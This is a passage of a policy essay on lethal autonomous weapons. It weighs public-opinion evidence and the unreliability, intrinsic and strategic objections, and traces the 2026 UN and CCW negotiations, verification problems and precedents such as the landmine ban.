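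The three statements do not isolate the intrinsic objection as well as Jungherr and colleagues intend. Someone who thinks machines make too many mistakes could agree with all of them, because none includes the assumption that the machine is accurate. Since this was a survey and not an experiment, it also cannot show whether believing in the principle causes people to reject the weapon.

To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more danger in AI were slightly more favourable to its military uses. They may think their country cannot leave a dangerous technology to its rivals, which would fit the 2018 survey, but the data cannot show whether this is the reason.

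### Why stated reasons and choices differ

Most of the Ipsos opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line, while the Americans in the drone experiment changed their choices when they read about accuracy. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings. Using two large American surveys, they distinguish how strongly people see an issue as moral from whether they care about the weapon itself or its results. They found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes still depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Someone who says that the weapons cross a moral line may mean that they will kill children. If so, the objection is moral, but making the weapons more accurate could resolve it.

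Wording could also explain part of the difference. Ipsos asked about a "moral line", whereas participants in the drone experiment explained their choice in their own words. In the group given no risk figures, most of those who preferred the piloted drone wrote about mistakes. Both methods can mislead, because people may agree with a ready-made reason they had never thought of, or invent a justification after they have chosen. Horowitz adds that many people find their moral attitudes hard to put into words.

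The experiments have limits. Respondents read an exact risk figure and had no reason to dispute it, whereas critics would challenge it in a real debate. Statements about accuracy may also change respondents' other beliefs, such as whether the mission will succeed. The commander in the story had already decided to strike, so respondents only chose between two drones, and someone who chose the autonomous drone might still vote to ban it.

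None of these experiments tested the main strategic objection, because nobody told respondents that the weapons might make war more likely or cause a rival to build its own. Asking what people would do if adversaries already had the weapons only tests the competitive argument for them.

Surveys of people closer to the technology provide even less evidence about reasons. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine-learning researchers what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Of the 225 who answered, 75% would avoid the project and 42% would resign or threaten to. As shares of all 306 researchers in that part of the survey, the figures are 55% and 31%. Only 40 of 281 answered the same question about military logistics, which suggests that the researchers objected to the weapons far more than to military work in general,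 though their answers don't include reasons.

### What public opinion can prove

Critics who appeal to the Martens clause need evidence of what the public conscience dictates. Horowitz concluded in 2016 that it was too early to claim that autonomous weapons violate the clause, because public opinion shifted so easily with how the weapons were described. Carpenter replied that conscience and opinion differ. If pollsters tell Americans that torture works, some will say they support it, but that does not show they think it is right. In her own survey, supporters of autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect their country's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. She concluded that the public conscience favours caution even where opinion is divided.

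Carpenter's distinction is a good answer to Horowitz's experiment, which appealed mainly to military advantage, but a weaker answer to the later experiment. People who chose the autonomous drone because it was less likely to kill Nigerian civilians were following their consciences, and Carpenter accepts that protecting civilians is a moral reason to support the weapons.

Public opinion might also matter morally, whatever the law says. A government acts in its citizens' name, so if most of them find killing by machine repugnant, it has some reason not to do it. This argument does not require the citizens to be right. Similarly, a surgeon has a reason to respect a family's feelings about a dead relative's body even if she thinks those feelings are mistaken.

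Such reasons are usually weak, however, and other considerations can override them. A court may order an autopsy against the family's wishes to catch a murderer. Similarly, if an autonomous weapon would spare a hundred villagers whom a piloted one would kill, the discomfort of voters thousands of miles away is a poor reason to use the piloted one. A critic who thinks the revulsion reveals a real wrong has a stronger argument, but that argument depends on the wrong itself, so the critic has to say what it is.

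Leveringhaus's warning against relying on disgust applies here too. *“Just wrong,” “disgusting,” “grotesque”* (Weijers 2020) examines public rejection of technologies that might save lives. One example is the Policy Analysis Market, a 2003 Pentagon project to forecast political events in the Middle East by letting traders bet on them. Senators called it "grotesque" and "disgusting". They may have been right to oppose it, but those words do not show whether its forecasts would have saved lives.

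Public opinion deserves the most weight when little else is at stake. If an autonomous drone is no more accurate than a piloted one and offers no other important benefit, public dislike may be reason enough to keep the pilot. About 87% of the Americans who read that the risks were equal wanted to keep the pilot.

It also matters whose opinion counts. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) points out that most studies cover a single public, often in the United States or another Western country. The nine-country survey left out Ukraine and Russia, where people already live with these weapons or similar ones. In the drone experiment, Americans decided how to attack a Nigerian village. If respect for people's attitudes is a reason to restrict the weapons, the villagers' attitudes should count at least as much as the Americans', and the villagers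 might care more about the error rate than about who made the decision.

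## What rules each objection supports

If the objection is mainly to the error rate, it supports a rule that requires armies to test their drones and not use the ones that fail. Christof Heyns wanted to stop even the most accurate drone from choosing whom to kill. Governments can therefore agree that autonomous weapons need regulating and still disagree about most of what a treaty should contain.

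### From objection to rule

Someone who objects only that the weapons are unreliable should want tests, legal reviews, and limits on where, when and against which targets armies may use them. These limits should change with the evidence. If a drone sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks, an army can confine it to desert where nobody farms, then lift that limit once a new version stops making the mistake. The limits may also need tightening, for example when an enemy finds a way to fool the software.

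The intrinsic objection supports a lasting ban, because no test result can answer it. How much the ban should cover is less clear. Most proposals would ban only weapons that target people, so a machine could still find and attack tanks. But a tank has a crew of three or four. If it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill an infantryman, it is hard to see why it may decide to attack a tank with soldiers inside. A critic might answer that the machine has classified only a vehicle. People who object to software classifying human beings can give that answer, but Heyns could not, because he wanted a person to decide afresh each time whether to use force against another person.

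The strategic objection supports limits that rivals accept together, on the number of weapons, their size or how fast they may respond. Reciprocity matters much more to this objection than to the other two. A state that gives up its drone swarm to make a crisis safer may only make itself an easier target, so it needs its rival to give up something too and a way to verify that it has. By contrast, a state that tests its drones properly protects civilians whatever its enemies do, and a state that thinks killing by machine is wrong has a reason to abstain even if nobody else does.

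The table applies these rules to five weapons, all of which are assumed to work well:

| Weapon | Unreliability | Intrinsic wrong | Strategic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Sentry gun that shoots intruders | Allow | Ban | Probably allow, since it stays in one place |
| A few drones that search a desert for tanks | Allow | Disputed, because of the crews | Probably allow |
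| Thousands of machines that hunt missile submarines | Allow | Disputed, because of the crews | Limit |
| Mass-produced drones that hunt people | Allow | Ban | Ban or limit |

Suppose engineers improve a drone that hunts fighters in towns, so that it wrongly attacks one civilian in 100,000 encounters instead of one in 100. A government that follows the testing rule should now let the army use it, while one that follows the intrinsic rule should still forbid it. The improvement may also do strategic harm, because more armies and militias will want the drone.

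Governments could adopt all these rules and apply the strictest one in each case. But if the improved drone would kill fewer civilians than infantry would, the ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and someone who objected only to the errors would have no reason to accept that.

### What the Red Cross and the campaigners ask for

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes several of these rules. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also ban any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. They could not attack a civilian bus that an army borrows to move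 soldiers, because the bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it and may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon finds it.

The intrinsic objection supports a ban on targeting people, but the paper mentions ethics only in general terms and argues mostly on other grounds. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire them, and that police forces would use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort. A government could accept the point about surrender and still ask for the ban to end once a machine could recognise surrender. The danger that the weapons will spread is a more lasting reason for the ban, because better recognition would not reduce it.

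The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews. Before the November 2026 conference, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking for a treaty to be negotiated within one year. In their statement, published by Human Rights Watch (2026), the groups mention indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms, the loss of accountability and human dignity, but they do not say which of these would still justify a ban if the machines improved.

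"Meaningful human control" is a disputed standard for how much a person must know about and control a weapon's use of force. Ford, an American official, argued in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020) that the phrase is less simple than it seems. A fighter pilot decides whether to fire, but he knows about a distant enemy only through software that has already sorted the data from his sensors. If the display shows that an enemy aircraft is about to shoot, he will nearly always fire first. Ford concluded that people's judgement in designing and deploying a weapon may matter more for obeying the law than control at the moment of firing.

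That point is fair if control is meant to catch errors, because a pilot who cannot check the display adds little. It is a weaker reply to someone who wants a human to make the decision, since the pilot could still refuse. The phrase has helped campaigners partly because it leaves open what the control is for.

### What governments want

The American position is close to the rule that the reliability objection supports. Ford wrote that whether machines can make correct decisions in combat is an "empirical question" that tests might answer. He thought autonomous killing could be quite appropriate in a desert tank battle or a duel between underwater vehicles. He said the United States already reviewed its weapons before deploying them and would redesign any that failed until they passed. The Pentagon's directive similarly requires senior approval for many autonomous weapons but bans none.

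Ford also wanted China and Russia to improve their reviews, but relying on national reviews gave him no way to make them do so.

Russia also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. It has resisted any new restrictions by claiming that the weapons could reduce harm. Israel, which makes the Harpy, opposes binding rules too. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Stuart Russell listed Israel among the countries that gave some support to the American and Russian view that a ban was unnecessary.

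China told the CCW's experts in April 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. Its working paper described these weapons narrowly, as ones that nobody could stop once they had started, that would kill regardless of the target, and that would learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. No sensible military would want such a weapon, so a ban would have restricted China little. The problem in this description is loss of control, so China could support the ban and still build autonomous weapons that did what it wanted.

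Ukraine depends heavily on drones, but the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, counted it among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one in November 2026. Ukraine could hold this position without giving up much, because a pilot still chooses the target for drones with terminal guidance, and a treaty about machines that hunt people would not cover those drones. Ukraine would find it much harder to accept a limit on the total number of armed drones while Russia was attacking it.

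### The experts' text of September 2026

In 2023 the members of the CCW asked their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By September 2025, 42 countries thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later 76 did, including 70 of the convention's 128 members.

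The text that the group adopted in early September 2026 is not binding. It affirms that people must exercise judgement and control for an attack to comply with the law, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the governments that insisted on weakening the text. It says that in the final session the group deleted references to ethical considerations and to the weapons' design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The group also narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law.

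The cuts weakened the text. Without a reference to ethics, it gives less support to states that make the intrinsic objection. Its narrower scope leaves out human rights law, which matters most if police acquire the weapons. The ICRC had called the requirements of predictability and reliability essential when they appeared in the July draft. That draft already lacked the two rules the ICRC most wanted to add, the ban on targeting people and the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature.

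It is strange that reliability was among the items dropped, because it is the one concern that nearly every government shares. In 2020, the Pentagon adopted "reliable" and "traceable" as principles for its use of AI. A government may accept a standard at home but refuse to make it an international duty, because other states could then accuse it of falling short.

The definition creates a further difficulty because it now covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. That would have included a launcher, which a missile needs to fire, but not a weather station that only supplies useful data. The new wording could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds the target one day and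 a different sensor finds it the next.

Sari notes that states might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. A changing network would also be hard to test, because the combination that passed may not be the one used in war. Limits on the number of weapons would be even harder to apply, because it is unclear whether 200 sensors and 50 launchers that can work in any combination count as one autonomous weapon, 50 or several thousand.

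### The vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the vote as 163 states in favour and five against. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, so neither China nor Ukraine voted against it. The resolution is not binding, but the vote showed that few governments openly opposed negotiations.

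The CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents can block it. Its Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

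Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Diplomats then spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words, including "negotiate". Some delegations would not accept it, so the conference settled on "develop", as its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

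The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. In 2028 it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

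The subject of the mandate may matter as much as its legal form. The group is to work on how international humanitarian law applies to the weapons, how states should implement it, and "other possible measures". This suits the reliability objection, which is largely about that law's rules on distinction and precautions. The intrinsic objection fits if enough governments read the Martens clause as supporting it. The strategic objection fits badly, because the law on conduct in war does not cover how many drones a state may own in peacetime. A government that fears arms races would have to rely on the "other possible measures" or seek limits in another forum.

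Supporters could move negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, or negotiate among themselves. Russell points out that the Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after another consensus body had failed to agree on it. That treaty is still not in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so.

The value of a treaty without the main military powers depends on the objection. If killing by machine is inherently wrong, 100 states would do something worthwhile by renouncing it, and their example may make the practice shameful elsewhere. If the concern is unreliability, those states could agree on strict tests for their own weapons. But a treaty meant to slow an arms race between America, China and Russia achieves very little if none of them joins.

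### How anyone could check

Ford thought nobody could verify a ban. Inspectors could perhaps identify a weapon that was physically sealed off from all outside control, but most weapons have a radio link, and whether a person uses it to approve attacks depends on the software. He had heard a proposal for an international authority, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, to examine every weapon's source code. He replied that no state would hand over its most advanced code, and that a thief might steal it if one did. A state could also change the program the day after the inspection, or keep the radio link and have a computer at the other end approve attacks.

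He argued that a ban without inspection would bind only honest governments, so "the rules would work best where you needed them the least". Even inspection might not be enough. He said that Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons despite belonging to a treaty with detailed verification.

This reasoning weakens limits based on the strategic objection most. A government that thinks killing by machine is wrong can renounce it without proof that its rivals have done the same, as governments can with torture. It may be at a military disadvantage, but its reason for abstaining still applies.

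Even strategic limits can work with imperfect inspection. In the earlier example, each rival rated having the weapons alone at 4, neither having them at 3 and both having them at 2. Suppose they agree to abstain. A rival that cheats gets 4 if it isn't caught. If it is caught, the other builds too, and the cheat gets 2. If the chance of being caught is *d*, cheating is worth on average 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*. That is more than the 3 from keeping the agreement only if the chance of being caught is below 50%.

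The ratings are invented, and the calculation assumes that the honest state finds out about the cheating early enough to catch up. With software it might not, because a state could write the forbidden program in secret and load it into thousands of ordinary drones just before a war.

Physical things are easier to check than code. The 1972 treaty on missile defences could limit launch sites and large radars partly because satellites could see them. Behaviour can also be observed. In another 1972 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to keep their warships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other, and each navy could see whether the other complied. Rivals could similarly agree to keep armed swarms a certain distance from each other's ships and borders. That would give both governments more time in a crisis, and neither would have to read the other's code.

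### Three earlier bans

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons came mainly from strategic reasoning, such as Richard Nixon's conclusion that the weapons made America less secure, though revulsion at spreading disease also helped. The treaty has no way to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining. The United States still had reason to comply, because it believed it was better off without the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. The precedent therefore helps critics of autonomous weapons only if they can persuade powerful states that they don't need such weapons, which will be difficult while generals expect the weapons to win battles.

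The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, is the closest precedent for a ban based on an intrinsic objection. Governments banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently before any army had used them widely. The objection was to the cruelty of the injury, so making the lasers more accurate would not have answered it. But armies gave up little, because they kept their laser range-finders and target markers, and some officers feared that cheap blinding weapons would be used against their own troops. Autonomous weapons are much more useful than blinding lasers. They also cause the same wounds as piloted weapons, so campaigners have to explain what is cruel about how a machine selects its victims.

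The ban on anti-personnel mines is the most encouraging precedent for critics who base their objection on the harm that weapons do by mistake. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, and it may do so decades after the war has ended. Six non-governmental organisations began a campaign against mines in 1992. When the states in the CCW agreed only to tighter restrictions in 1996, sympathetic governments negotiated a complete ban outside it and signed it in 1997.

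The United States had proposed an exception for mines that switch themselves off after a set time, but the treaty's supporters rejected it. Such mines would have reduced the danger after a war, but a child could still have stepped on one while it was active. So an objection to indiscriminate harm led to a permanent ban, even though engineers had found a way to reduce part of that harm. A similar ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to defend if the weapons could recognise a child, which no ordinary mine can do.

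America, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, though more than 160 states did. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia. They had decided that they needed mines, even though they had not changed their minds about whether mines can recognise children.

### A limit on size

In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to look for a compromise. One idea was to ban only small weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge for those that attack people. Russell compares this with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that burst inside the body. Russell says the ban still roughly holds.

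The minimum weight addresses Russell's fear of mass killing by a few people. A shipping container could hold a million of the tiny drones he describes. If each drone had to weigh at least 5 kg, a container that carries 25 tonnes could hold no more than 5,000, so an attacker would need 200 containers to carry a million. A state could still assemble that many, but the effort would be harder to hide, and a terrorist group would probably find it impossible. The major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, which makes the idea easier for them to accept.

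A treaty that banned only small autonomous weapons would do nothing to meet the intrinsic objection, and might make matters worse. Russell admits that such a treaty would in practice accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill. The Kargu, the drone used in Libya, carries about 1.4 kg of explosive, so a treaty that copied the 400-gram threshold of the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration would permit it.

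Inspectors could weigh a drone more easily than they could examine its code, but they would still have to decide whether a small drone was autonomous, unless the treaty banned all small armed drones. Russell also expects manufacturers to keep pushing for smaller weapons and a black market to appear. He calls the weight limit better than nothing but prefers a total ban, partly because he thinks moral simplicity has helped the bans on chemical and biological weapons work.

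### Whether mixed reasons help

The roughly 100 states that want binding rules probably have different reasons, which partly explains why so many states want them. The campaign against landmines also brought together people with different concerns, including surgeons, aid workers and veterans, and it helped that they all asked for the same thing.

An opponent can easily split a coalition like this by offering a rule that satisfies only some of its members. A promise of strict testing should be enough for a government that worries only about errors, and a size limit might be enough for one that fears only cheap swarms. Neither addresses the Holy See's objection to any weapon that hides who is responsible. Governments that would accept the narrower rule then have to choose between taking it and holding out in support of allies whose deeper objection they do not share.

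A ban on weapons that target people is probably the rule least likely to split the coalition. These weapons are the most likely to mistake a civilian for a fighter, the intrinsic objection is mainly about them, and their smallest versions are the weapons Russell fears most. A government could support the ban on any of these grounds. Few people outside the strategic debate object strongly to submarine-hunting machines, so a campaign that insisted on banning them too would lose supporters.

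Agreement on anti-personnel weapons may still weaken with time. If the machines become much more accurate before the experts report in 2028, some governments will start to question giving them up. Negotiators could keep those governments' support by promising to reconsider the ban when tests showed that a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers. But the states that object in principle would have good reason to refuse, because the treaty would then treat killing by machine as an unsolved technical problem.
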